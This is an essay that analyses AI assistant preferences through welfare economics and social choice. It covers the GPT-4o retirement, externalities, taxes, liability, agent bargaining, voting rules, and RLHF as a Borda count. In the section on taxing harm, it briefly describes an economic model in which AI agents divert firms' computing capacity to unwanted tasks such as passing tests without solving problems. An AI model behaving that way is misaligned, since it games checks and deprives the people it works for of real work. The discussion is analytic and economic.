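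If these results hold up, they fit Galbraith's argument in an unexpected way. Providers did not invent lonely people's desire for company, but if assistants slightly reduce people's contact with each other, they also slightly increase the demand for company that a warm assistant can then meet. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that among users of the companion service Character.AI, sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The study only observed people over time, so something else in their lives may explain the pattern.

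Kirk and colleagues found no such effect on social health, but they compared warm AI with cold AI, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared using AI with not using it. An assistant could displace human contact whatever its tone, by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model is a rougher test of how attached its users have become. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* collected 61,846 posts from eight months of the campaign to keep it.

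Some of the campaigners had lost a tool they relied on. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers, many of whom found its successor less creative and less reliable. These are switching costs and fair complaints about quality, which don't require any change in what the users wanted from an assistant.

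Others described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, their protests are partly a product of the model. But a person who had always wanted a warm, patient listener and first found one in GPT-4o would have written much the same posts. Nobody measured what these users wanted before they started using it, so the posts don't show whether GPT-4o created the want or was the first to satisfy it.

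Adaptive preferences would also explain the protests, since people would resist losing what they were used to and might later resist losing GPT-5. To check this, researchers would have to follow the same users for months after the switch, including those who never posted.

OpenAI and the campaigners also disagreed about which preferences should count. The company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, while many campaigners saw their relationship with the old model as part of its value. The campaigners had a strong case if the standard is what users preferred after months with GPT-4o. OpenAI may well be right, but it can't defend its position by pointing to what its customers chose. It needs another standard, such as what users would want on reflection or what is good for their health.

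## Effects on people outside the transaction

An *externality* is an unpriced effect of a purchase on people other than the buyer and seller, such as the smell of rye that bothered the neighbors in the bread village. The first welfare theorem assumes there are no externalities. When there are many, a market can give every buyer the assistant they like best and still leave all of them worse off than they could be, because other people's assistants affect them too.

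### Who an assistant's behavior affects

| People affected | Examples | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Tone, length, warnings about the user's own health | Choose another assistant |
| Identifiable others | The person who receives an email the assistant wrote, or the owner of a website on which it acts | Refuse, block, complain or sue |
| Everyone | Help with cyberattacks, feedback that changes a shared model | Very little as individuals |

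The same behavior can belong in more than one row. Giving drug doses without warnings affects only the user when they ask about their own prescription, but it affects a patient when the user is a nurse. Flattery can affect someone the user has quarreled with. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the chatbot received only the user's side of a real conflict, and flattery made users less willing to make amends. The other person in the conflict had no say in which chatbot the user consulted.

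Agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks through websites and other software, affect people other than their users more directly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, warns that aligning an agent with a single user ignores the costs to third parties and might embolden people with bad intentions. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of the costs that one firm's agents can impose on others. A company harmed by another firm's agents can't solve the problem by choosing a better assistant for itself.

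Users can also affect one another through training. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures this by comparing a person's welfare under a model trained on everyone's data with their welfare under a model trained without one contributor's data. Suppose three people want frankness levels of 2, 4 and 9, and training produces the average, 5. Without the third person, the model would settle at 3. The third person's feedback therefore moves the model from 1 point to 3 points away from the first person's ideal, but the model remains 1 point away from the second person's ideal.

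### Why users choose too little restraint

Suppose an agent books tables at five restaurants and cancels four of them just before dinner. Its user gains $3 worth of flexibility, and each of the four restaurants loses $10. A more considerate agent would book one table, but users have no reason to prefer it, so competition for users won't produce it. The restaurants can protect themselves by charging a $10 deposit. The user then pays for the harm and has a reason to prefer the considerate agent. However, someone who receives a manipulative email has no practical way to charge the sender for the harm.

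Self-defense works even less well when everyone shares the harm. Suppose a million people choose between a cautious assistant and a permissive one at the same price. The permissive one refuses fewer requests, which is worth $1 a month to each user. But each person who uses it adds $3 a month to the losses from cyberattacks, spread evenly over the million people. A user who chooses it gains $1 and bears only $0.000003 of the loss they add, so everyone chooses it. Each person then gains $1 and loses $3, so each would be $2 a month better off if everyone used the cautious assistant.

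Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. Everyone benefits from other people's restraint whether or not they show any themselves. Some users would still choose a cautious assistant, because giving up $1 saves other people $3, which is worthwhile to anyone who cares about strangers' losses at least a third as much as their own. But they would have to know about the harm, and people who intend to misuse an assistant are the least likely to pick a cautious one.

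Providers refuse some harmful requests regardless of demand, as OpenAI's root rules require. They have reputations to protect and laws to obey. But one provider's refusal does little to protect the public if the person can get the same help from a rival or an open-weight model.

### What people want from other people's cars

Before AI assistants were common, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) examined a similar conflict in driverless cars. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, they surveyed 1,928 Americans online in 2015 about cars that face an unavoidable crash. A car could protect its passengers at all costs, or sacrifice them when that would save more lives. The table lists results from four of the six surveys. The buying questions used a scale up to 100.

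| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, imagining a family member on board? | Median of 19 for the sacrificing car, 50 for the protective one |
| 267 | How many of 100 points do you give a car that sacrifices its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
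| 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car with and without a government rule requiring sacrifice? | Median of 21 with the rule, 59 without |

People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and wanted others to have them, but were less willing to buy one themselves. Most also opposed requiring such cars by law. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but could also backfire, because delaying the adoption of a safer technology could cause more deaths than the rule would prevent.

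Later studies found that the gap depends heavily on which role people imagine themselves in. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik report three experiments with 300 people each. In the first, participants divided £50,000 between the two cars. Those who imagined themselves as the passenger offered about £10,000 less for the sacrificing car than for the protective one. Those told they might be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians offered about £30,000 more for the sacrificing car. The second experiment gave similar results.

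Martin and colleagues argue that the original surveys created the gap by showing only the passenger's point of view, when buyers are pedestrians too. But when buyers are walking, the danger comes mainly from other people's cars, and they choose only their own. The second version of the question, which includes the pedestrian's point of view, is therefore closer to asking which rule people want every car to follow.

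Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues found a much smaller gap among 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan (*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, 2022). In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose that setting for their own. In Japan, 55% thought all cars should save pedestrians, and 57% would choose that setting for their own. When British participants imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, the share choosing to protect the occupants rose from 23% to 57%. When they imagined the relative as a pedestrian, half chose to protect pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a study of 580 people in China who had no moral preference between protecting occupants and saving the most lives, but would pay more for a car that protected its occupants.

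Mandates were unpopular again. In the UK, 74% said they were likely to buy a driverless car, but only 47% would do so if every car had to protect its occupants. In Japan, the figure fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. Participants answered the initial question before the survey described the possible settings, so learning about them may explain part of the drop.

All these purchases were hypothetical, and an extra refusal from an assistant is a much smaller sacrifice than a life, so the surveys don't show how many users would accept refusals for the sake of strangers. They do suggest that people can sincerely want others to buy a restrained product that they would not buy themselves, and that thinking about possible victims narrows the difference between the two preferences.

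### When people care what others use

In the examples so far, people outside the transaction have lost money or safety. Someone may also dislike what other people do with their assistants. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls preferences about what others receive "nosy". In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that such preferences can make individual freedom conflict with Pareto efficiency.

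Sen's example was about who should read a racy novel, but it works equally well with an uncensored assistant. Suppose there is a single account, which Ana, Ben or nobody will use. Ana finds the assistant distasteful and would most like nobody to use it, but she would rather use it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben would enjoy using it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of Ana having to use it.

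| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Nobody | Ana | Ben |
| Ben | Ana | Ben | Nobody |

If Ana may decide whether she uses the assistant, "nobody" beats "Ana". If Ben may decide whether he uses it, "Ben" beats "nobody". But both of them prefer "Ana" to "Ben", so efficiency requires that "Ana" beat "Ben", and every option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can, for every possible set of preferences, both respect unanimous preferences and give each person control over even one choice in their own life.

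The market lets each person choose for themselves, so Ben gets the account. By the full rankings this is inefficient, since both would rather Ana had it. They could sign a contract requiring Ana to use the assistant, which she dislikes, and Ben, who wants it, to stay away from it. Somebody would then have to check what each of them does in private.

A defender of the market can avoid the paradox by ignoring nosy preferences. If only their preferences about their own use count, Ben wants the assistant and Ana doesn't, so the market's result suits both. In 1969, Arrow called the choice of whether to count nosy preferences a "deep problem". If people spend money to support laws about other people's behavior, then by the usual economic test that behavior affects their welfare. Ignoring these preferences requires a further value judgment, which Arrow associated with John Stuart Mill, that some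 preferences are illegitimate infringements of other people's freedom.

Ignoring all nosy preferences would go too far, because *Aggregation* counts as nosy both a wish that others not see bomb-making instructions and a wish to protect people from their own choices. A useful test is whether someone would be worse off even if they never learned what the other person had done. A bomb victim would be, but Ana would not be if Ben used the assistant quietly at home. The test doesn't settle every dispute. People who believe that companion chatbots make a whole generation worse at friendship think they are describing a harm, while their opponents see only disapproval. Better evidence on the effects could resolve part of that disagreement.

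### Taxing the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does. In the example with a million users, a $3 monthly tax on the permissive assistant would lead everyone who values it at only $1 more than the cautious one to choose the cautious one. A tax has an advantage over a ban because a security researcher who gets $10 of extra value from the permissive assistant would pay the tax and keep using it.

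A $3 tax works if every user causes $3 of harm, but that figure may be an average. Suppose that one user in 1,000 does $3,000 of damage a month and the rest do none. If each attacker makes $500 a month, the tax won't stop them. The other 999,000 users would switch and lose $1 each, and the damage would stay the same. The tax would reduce the damage only if it fell on attacks instead of the assistant, but a provider often can't tell an attacker from a defender who asks the same question.

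Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic about taxes on things that are easy to measure. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority even when other legislation would need more votes. But firms may move the taxed activity abroad or pass the cost on to people the tax was not meant to burden. Faivre and Cen think taxes are poorly suited to harms to rights, such as privacy loss and discrimination.

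The American proposals they describe mostly tax the industry's size or its use of resources. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. A kilowatt-hour costs the same whether a model uses it to help with homework or to run a phishing campaign, so a tax on electricity gives providers no reason to change how their assistants behave, though it could help pay for oversight.

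Pinter's economic model illustrates how a broad tax on AI can misfire. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the firms don't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Price changes partly limit this diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms want fewer workers alongside them, so wages fall and the agents' remaining useful work becomes more profitable. An agent that puts some weight on profit then has a reason to divert less.

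But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms together. Investors in AI capacity take this risk as given, although their combined investment increases it. In the single-industry version, they install too much capacity under the conditions Pinter sets out, and a small coordinated cut would help everyone.

The result can reverse with two industries. In Pinter's example, final goods require both software and devices. More AI in the device industry increases diversion there, but it also makes software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, the agents in the software industry return to useful work, and total diversion falls. In this example, a small charge on AI capacity therefore raises or lowers overall human welfare depending on which industry it falls on. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values for the single-industry version. Their central answers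 implied little diversion for now, which is weak evidence that such a charge is not urgent.

Regulators also rarely know the size of a harm in advance. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes that each firm pay or receive an amount based on the gap between its conduct and the market average, at a rate tied to a public measure of the overall result. For example, providers whose models assisted more attacks than average could pay those whose models assisted fewer, at a higher rate in years with greater losses. The regulator would not have to forecast the losses, but someone would still have to trace the attacks to particular models.

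### Making someone liable

Liability imposes charges only after harm happens, so ordinary users pay nothing. It works best for identifiable victims, because they know they have suffered a loss and often know who caused it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out that concerns about AI agents are mostly about whether software does what its user wants, while agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, already covers how agents affect third parties as well.

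Liability deters attackers less well. Suppose victims identify one attacker in ten. An attacker who causes $3,000 of damage then pays $300 on average, less than the $500 the attack brings in. Courts could make up for this by demanding $30,000 from each attacker who is caught, but few could pay that much.

Providers can pay damages, and they are easy to find. If they were liable for attacks that their models assisted, they would have a reason to invest in detecting those attacks, but also to refuse too many requests. A provider earns perhaps $20 a month from a chemistry student, and could lose millions if one customer in a million turned out to be a poisoner. Making providers liable only when they fail to take reasonable precautions would reduce this problem. But courts would then have to decide which refusals are reasonable, and that kind of decision was supposed to be left to the market.

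Responsibility is harder to assign when customers choose how a product behaves. Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a car's moral algorithm is to blame for what it does. The same question arises when a provider allows a permissive setting, an operator turns it on, and a user exploits it. Holding only the user responsible would give the provider and operator little reason to be careful.

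### A price for each person affected

In principle, a market could price externalities directly. Suppose Ben's assistant costs $5 to run and does $2 of harm to Ana. Ben could pay $7, of which $5 goes to the provider and $2 to Ana. Arrow showed that efficiency requires the prices for everyone affected by a purchase to add up to its cost, as they do here if Ana's price is counted as minus $2. Economists call these individual prices *Lindahl prices*.

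Personalized prices work badly when many people share a benefit, because each person's price depends on information that only that person has. Suppose a safeguard against phishing would cost $6 million and would save three banks $5 million, $3 million and $1 million. It is worth building, and if the banks split the cost in proportion to their stated benefits, the first bank would pay $3.33 million if all three were honest. If it claimed to gain only $2 million, the stated benefits would still cover the cost, and it would pay just $2 million. But if the second bank also claimed to gain only $1 million, the total would fall to $4 million and nobody would build the safeguard. With a million beneficiaries, one person's answer would almost never determine whether the safeguard was built, so everyone would have a reason to claim no benefit.

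Charging only those who want protection doesn't help when a safeguard protects everyone. Arrow's example was clean air, which nobody can supply to one resident and withhold from a neighbor.

Even if everyone told the truth, there might be no prices at which supply equals demand. David Starrett showed in 1972 that harmful externalities tend to violate the convexity assumption of the second welfare theorem, because a victim that has shut down can't lose any more. Suppose a web forum earns $100 a day and loses $10 of that for every thousand visits by AI agents. It closes at 10,000 visits, so it earns nothing with either 10,000 or 20,000. Convexity would require it to earn at least $50 with 10,000 visits, because that is halfway between no visits and 20,000.

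Suppose also that users want 4,000 visits and value them at $15 per thousand. The best outcome is for the forum to stay open and receive those visits, since they are worth $60 to users and cost the forum $40. But no price makes supply equal demand. At any price above zero, including the $10 per thousand that matches its cost, the forum would rather close and offer to sell a million visits. At a price of zero, it would sell none. The efficient outcome therefore can't be a competitive equilibrium. The law could fix this by limiting the forum to selling fewer than 10,000 visits, but someone would need to know where to set the limit.

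### Bargaining through AI agents

Ronald Coase argued that people could settle externalities privately if bargaining were easy. A polluter and a neighbor would agree on a payment, and both would be better off than under a complete ban or no limits. Bargaining is usually difficult, especially among many people. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, a Google DeepMind policy researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove much of this difficulty.

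In one of Krier's examples, an agent whose user has a child with asthma quotes diesel trucks a high price to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach a hospital, the agents drop the price. The same method could help the restaurants, whose agents could quote each diner's agent a fee for late cancellations.

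Even when bargaining is easy, someone must first decide who has which rights. Senders of spam must pay recipients who have a right to be left alone, but if senders have a right to send it, recipients must pay them to stop. People may then threaten to send spam just to collect the money. Krier acknowledges that the choice of who gets the right affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply only because they need cash. Krier therefore calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice and leaves any changes to democratic politics.

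Agents could also bargain too hard. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners and would pay up to $150,000 in total, while the owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. Krier suggests that the owners privately enter their minimums and all receive the same price, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But if the price has to satisfy everyone, the highest minimum sets it. The third owner could claim to need $45,000, and all three would get that much. Krier also proposes charging owners an annual fee proportional to the price they claim, which would make exaggerating expensive.

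It is uncertain whether agents would reduce bargaining costs overall. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. Congestion could occur if, for example, a restaurant that can negotiate with a thousand agents an hour receives ten thousand requests. The researchers consider the net effect on welfare an open empirical question.

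Bargaining is least useful for the worst harms. Krier concedes that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and assigns such cases to the state, which would set limits that no agent may cross at any price. Every variant of an assistant would then refuse to help make a biological weapon, however much some customers would pay for one that would help.

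## The market rule and voting rules compared

When every assistant has to obey the same limit, people can't each buy the version they prefer, and voting is the usual alternative. But different voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. A market can also produce different results from the same rankings, depending on how many firms there are and how much each person spends.

### One hundred users

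Suppose 100 people use an assistant that could be strict, balanced or permissive about which requests it refuses. They rank the three variants as follows:

- 40 people: strict, balanced, permissive
- 35 people: permissive, balanced, strict
- 25 people: balanced, permissive, strict

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: most first choices wins | Strict 40, permissive 35, balanced 25 | Strict |
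| Instant runoff: the variant with the fewest first choices drops out, and its votes go to the next choice | Balanced drops out, and its 25 votes go to permissive, which wins 60–40 | Permissive |
| Borda count: 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second | Balanced 125, permissive 95, strict 80 | Balanced |
| Pairwise majority: the variant that wins every head-to-head vote | Balanced beats strict 60–40 and permissive 65–35 | Balanced |
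| Market with all three variants | Everyone buys their favorite | 40 strict, 35 permissive, 25 balanced |
| Market with two firms and one variant each | Depends on spending | Permissive from both firms |

The voting rules differ in which parts of the rankings they use. Plurality counts only first choices, so strict isn't penalized for being the last choice of 60 people. Instant runoff also counts the second choices of people whose favorite is eliminated. It never uses the second choices of the 40 people who rank strict first, all of whom prefer balanced to permissive. The Borda count and pairwise majority use every comparison, and balanced does well under both because nobody ranks it last.

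In the market with three variants, all 100 people get their favorite, provided that the variants cost the same and nobody minds which one others use.

With two firms, how much each user pays affects which variants are offered. Suppose each firm can offer only one variant, and everyone buys whichever of the two they prefer. The 35 people who like permissive best are heavy users who pay $30 each, and everyone else pays $10. If both firms offer permissive, they split $1,700 and earn $850 each. A firm that switched to balanced would attract 65 of the 100 users but earn only $650, and one that switched to strict would earn $400. So neither switches, and 40 people get the variant they like least. From any other starting point, at least one firm could earn more by switching to permissive.

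If everyone paid $10, both firms would offer balanced. A two-firm market of this kind works like pairwise majority voting with votes weighted by spending. The result changes from balanced to permissive once the 35 heavy users pay more than about $18.57 each, because they then provide over half the money. More competition helps the losers a little, since with three firms, two would offer permissive and one balanced, giving the 40 strict users their second choice.

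### Nine properties

| Property | Market rule | Voting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | One per buyer, if firms offer variety | One for everyone |
| Weight of each person | In proportion to spending | Equal, among those who may vote |
| Strength of preference | Counts if the person can pay | Usually ignored |
| Minorities | Served if they can cover the cost of a variant | Outvoted, unless the rule protects them |
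| People who don't use assistants | No say | Can vote |
| Manipulation | Hard for one buyer in a large market, easier for large firms | Sometimes possible under any rule that isn't a dictatorship |
| Efficiency | Guaranteed under the conditions of the first welfare theorem | Depends on which options are on the ballot |
| Bundling | One price covers all of an assistant's behavior | People can vote on each behavior separately |
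| Who answers for the result | Each provider for its own product, nobody for the whole | Whoever organizes the vote and carries it out |

None of the four voting rules would choose a variant if everyone preferred another one on the ballot. But each gives all 100 people the same variant. If people care only about their own assistant, letting each person choose their own variant would make at least 60 of them better off and nobody worse off. If the strict users worry about what permissive assistants do to other people, this is no longer true, and a uniform rule may be the efficient one.

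The strength of a preference can matter more than the number of people who hold it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers the welfare of each of 80 students by 1 unit and raises the welfare of each of the other 20 by 30 units. Including the information would raise total welfare by 520 units, but the students would vote against it 80 to 20.

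The market rule does register strong preferences, but only through money, which the 20 students in this example lack. Neither rule serves them well if everyone gets the same assistant. An assistant that asked about family income could mention the grant only to students who might qualify, and the conflict would mostly disappear.

The row on manipulation is based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies to rules that pick a single winner when at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order.

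In the instant runoff of the 100-user example, voters can get a better result by ranking the options falsely. Permissive wins if everyone ranks sincerely, which is the worst result for the 40 people who like strict best. If eight of them move balanced to the top of their ballots, strict has 32 first choices, balanced 33 and permissive 35. Strict then drops out, its votes go to balanced, and balanced wins 65–35. With only seven false ballots, permissive would still win, so the eighth voter's false ballot changes the result.

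Restricting the possible preferences can remove the problem. *Aggregation* covers *single-peaked* preferences, in which the options lie on a line and people like an option less the farther it is from their favorite in either direction. The 100 users fit this pattern, with balanced in the middle. If everyone names a favorite and the median wins, the result is balanced, and nobody can gain by lying. Someone who prefers strict can't bring the median closer to strict by naming something else. This works for a single setting, such as how often an assistant refuses, but it is less useful for the assistant's behavior as a whole, because people who agree about refusals may disagree about flattery.

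### Buchanan's six contrasts

James Buchanan, who rejected the search for a social ranking, also compared individual choice in a market and in a voting booth. *Vote et marché* (Buchanan, 1954), a French translation of *Individual Choice in Voting and the Market*, describes six contrasts between ideal versions of the two.

Buchanan first compares how certain buyers and voters are of what their choices will bring. Buyers get what they choose, but a single vote hardly affects what anyone gets. In the 100-user example, balanced wins its head-to-head votes by 20 and 30, so no single ballot changes the result. Buchanan assumed that people know the options equally well in both settings. Subscribers to AI assistants are less certain than the buyers he had in mind, because they know which product they will get but not whether it will steer them toward a sponsor or how it will behave after the next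 update.

Voters also know they are helping to decide for everyone, and Buchanan expected this to change their choices. They may follow their values instead of their tastes, like someone who votes for Prohibition and still visits a bootlegger. Or they may want a rule because it binds other people too. For example, a business owner who puts up billboards might vote to ban all billboards.

This contrast applies well to AI. The million users in the earlier example all buy the permissive assistant, but all of them could vote for the cautious one purely out of self-interest. In the driverless car surveys, people similarly wanted others to have one kind of car but would buy another themselves. Buchanan allowed an exception for buyers who consider the wider effects of their purchases, as in a consumer boycott, and the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT fits this exception.

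One advantage of the market over voting is that people are more responsible for their choices. A buyer bears the consequences of a bad choice, whereas responsibility for a vote is spread over everyone, and a voter can stay home. Buchanan suspected that some apparently public-spirited votes come from people who haven't thought about the drawbacks. A voter might support a warning on every medical answer because it sounds prudent, but a nurse who has to scroll past 50 warnings a day has a better idea of the drawbacks. Buchanan also noted that the drawbacks a buyer weighs carefully may not be all the drawbacks for society. Nurses, for example, have little reason to consider people who would misread an answer without warnings.

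Buchanan's contrast between finely divisible market choices and votes that are usually all or nothing partly reverses for AI. In his account, someone who wants more of one good can buy a little less of another. Boettke and Leeson similarly write that markets "unbundle" people's choices. An AI subscription, however, bundles an assistant's traits, so someone who likes its frankness but dislikes its refusals has to take or leave both unless the settings let them change one. A ballot could ask about each separately.

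Voting on each question separately is a problem when a voter's answer to one question depends on the outcome of another. For example, someone might accept a permissive assistant only if it is also frank about risks, but separate votes could produce an assistant that is permissive and evasive.

Buchanan thought the market's clearest advantage over voting was that it avoids coercion. A voter may have to live under a result they voted against, but a buyer is never in a dissenting minority, because every dollar buys what its owner chose. His one qualification was that when production is indivisible, a dollar can be "lost" if too few other people want the same product. This applies to much of the market for assistants, which has few providers and high training costs. The 40 strict users in the two-firm example get their last choice, and some users of GPT-4o lost a model they were paying for.

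Buchanan would probably have answered that this is different from losing a vote. A buyer could not have chosen GPT-4o if OpenAI had never made it, and ballots also leave out options. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help someone who has to use whichever assistant their employer or airline has chosen.

The remaining difference between the rules is how they distribute power, since people have equal votes but unequal budgets. In the two-firm example, 35 people outweigh 65. Buchanan insisted that unequal budgets are an inequality of power, not of freedom, and that a society could correct it by redistributing income and then leave the choices to the market. That solution has limited practical use here because nobody is likely to redistribute income to make assistants stricter.

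Buchanan favored the market for individual freedom and for careful, consistent choices. He thought voting might be better at drawing out people's concern for the general interest, and that it suits a society that wants everyone to have equal power. He also pointed out that people have to vote on which method to use and how far to redistribute income first. He thought voters would give up the market when its results conflicted badly enough with their view of social welfare, or with their own interests, to justify the loss of freedom.

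### Preference training as a Borda count

Companies already use a kind of voting when they train assistants. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, gives each answer a score that predicts these picks, and the company trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *z* is

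1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))),

where *r* is the score. The method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters really do want different things, the scores rank the answers by their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, which runs roughly as follows.

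1. An answer's Borda count is equivalent to its average win rate against the other answers. Among the 100 users, balanced wins 60% of comparisons with strict and 65% with permissive, for an average of 62.5%. This is the same as 125 points out of a possible 200.
2. The scores fit the data best when no small change to any score would improve the fit. This happens when every answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
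3. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate.
4. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the actual average win rates.

If we set the score of balanced answers to 0, the best fit gives permissive answers −0.41 and strict answers −0.61. Training multiplies the assistant's original probability of giving an answer by exp(*k* × score), up to a constant, where *k* measures how hard the company pushes for high scores. If the assistant started out giving all three kinds of answer equally often, *k* = 1 would produce 45% balanced, 30% permissive and 25% strict answers. With *k* = 10, 98% would be balanced, so hard optimization can turn a moderate lead among raters into near-uniform behavior.

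*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) objects that a Borda count can override a majority. In its example, two of five people rank three colors red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although a majority likes blue best. Without green, blue would win by 3 votes to 2.

The set of options is especially arbitrary in AI training, because the model usually generates the answers that raters compare, and it often words the same idea in several ways. Suppose the raters in the color example saw one red answer, one green answer and four nearly identical blue ones. Blue's average win rate would be 54% and red's 52%, so blue would now win. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must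 be to count as near-copies.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the three people who prefer blue claimed to like red least, red would fall to 4 points and blue would win with 6. Alternatively, the two red supporters may have misreported their preferences. If they really preferred blue to green, honest rankings would have given blue 8 points and red 7. The company sees only the rankings, so it can't tell whether they are honest. One false report matters more here than in a national election because far fewer people supply the ratings. Conitzer and colleagues mention crowdwork sites such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork as common places to recruit raters.

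Decisions that look technical can change the voting rule. Many developers keep only the majority's pick for each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Under that rule, blue wins the color example. The raters would not be able to tell which rule was used to count their votes.

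The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater liked less. None of the four voting rules in the 100-user example would do this. *Aggregation* adds that companies often oversample some kinds of answers, such as long or controversial ones, which also changes the implicit rule. The Borda count is therefore a useful approximation of what training does, but it doesn't exactly describe any particular assistant.

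### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count with a *maximal lottery*. This rule picks an answer at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat this one on average in head-to-head votes. If one answer beats all the others, the rule always picks it, so for the 100 users it would always pick the balanced answer.

When majorities form a cycle, the rule can spread probability across several options. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, the lottery loses by 1 vote when it draws B and wins by 7 when it draws C. The expected loss and gain cancel out, since 7/11 × 1 = 1/11 × 7. The lottery also ties on average against B and against C. C is the Borda winner, but the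 lottery picks it least often.

Developers can approximate a maximal lottery by training a model against copies of itself and rewarding the answer that people would prefer. This method is called *Nash learning from human feedback*. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters are highly consistent, its worst-case loss of average welfare is close to the smallest possible for any method that sees only anonymous comparisons. In the same setting, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad.

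*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making alignment proportional to the population instead, which is meant to help minorities. Taken literally, this would give each of the 100 users a strict answer 40% of the time, a permissive one 35% and a balanced one 25%. Users would then get their favorite 34.5% of the time on average (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²). That is lower than the 40% who would get their favorite if every answer were strict, and the 100% who would in a market with three variants.

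Randomizing makes sense for some requests. If thousands of people ask for a poem or for views on a contested question, varied answers may be better than the same one every time. But someone asking about drug doses probably doesn't want the assistant to choose its safety policy at random.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted.

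The organizers then ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. For example, a statement with support from 95% of one group and 30% of the other scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so this statement would fail even if the first group were four times as large as the second, which would put overall support at 82%. The rule protects minorities by giving each group something close to a veto.

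As a result, the vote left some of the most disputed questions unanswered. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same project, lists two statements that failed for lack of consensus. Under one, the AI would put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and under the other, it would put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. When individual and collective interests conflict and the agreed principles don't cover the case, a model's behavior comes from the rest of its training, which the company controls.

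The public's principles shared about half their ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each set of principles and found no significant difference in how helpful or harmless people judged the two models. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test.

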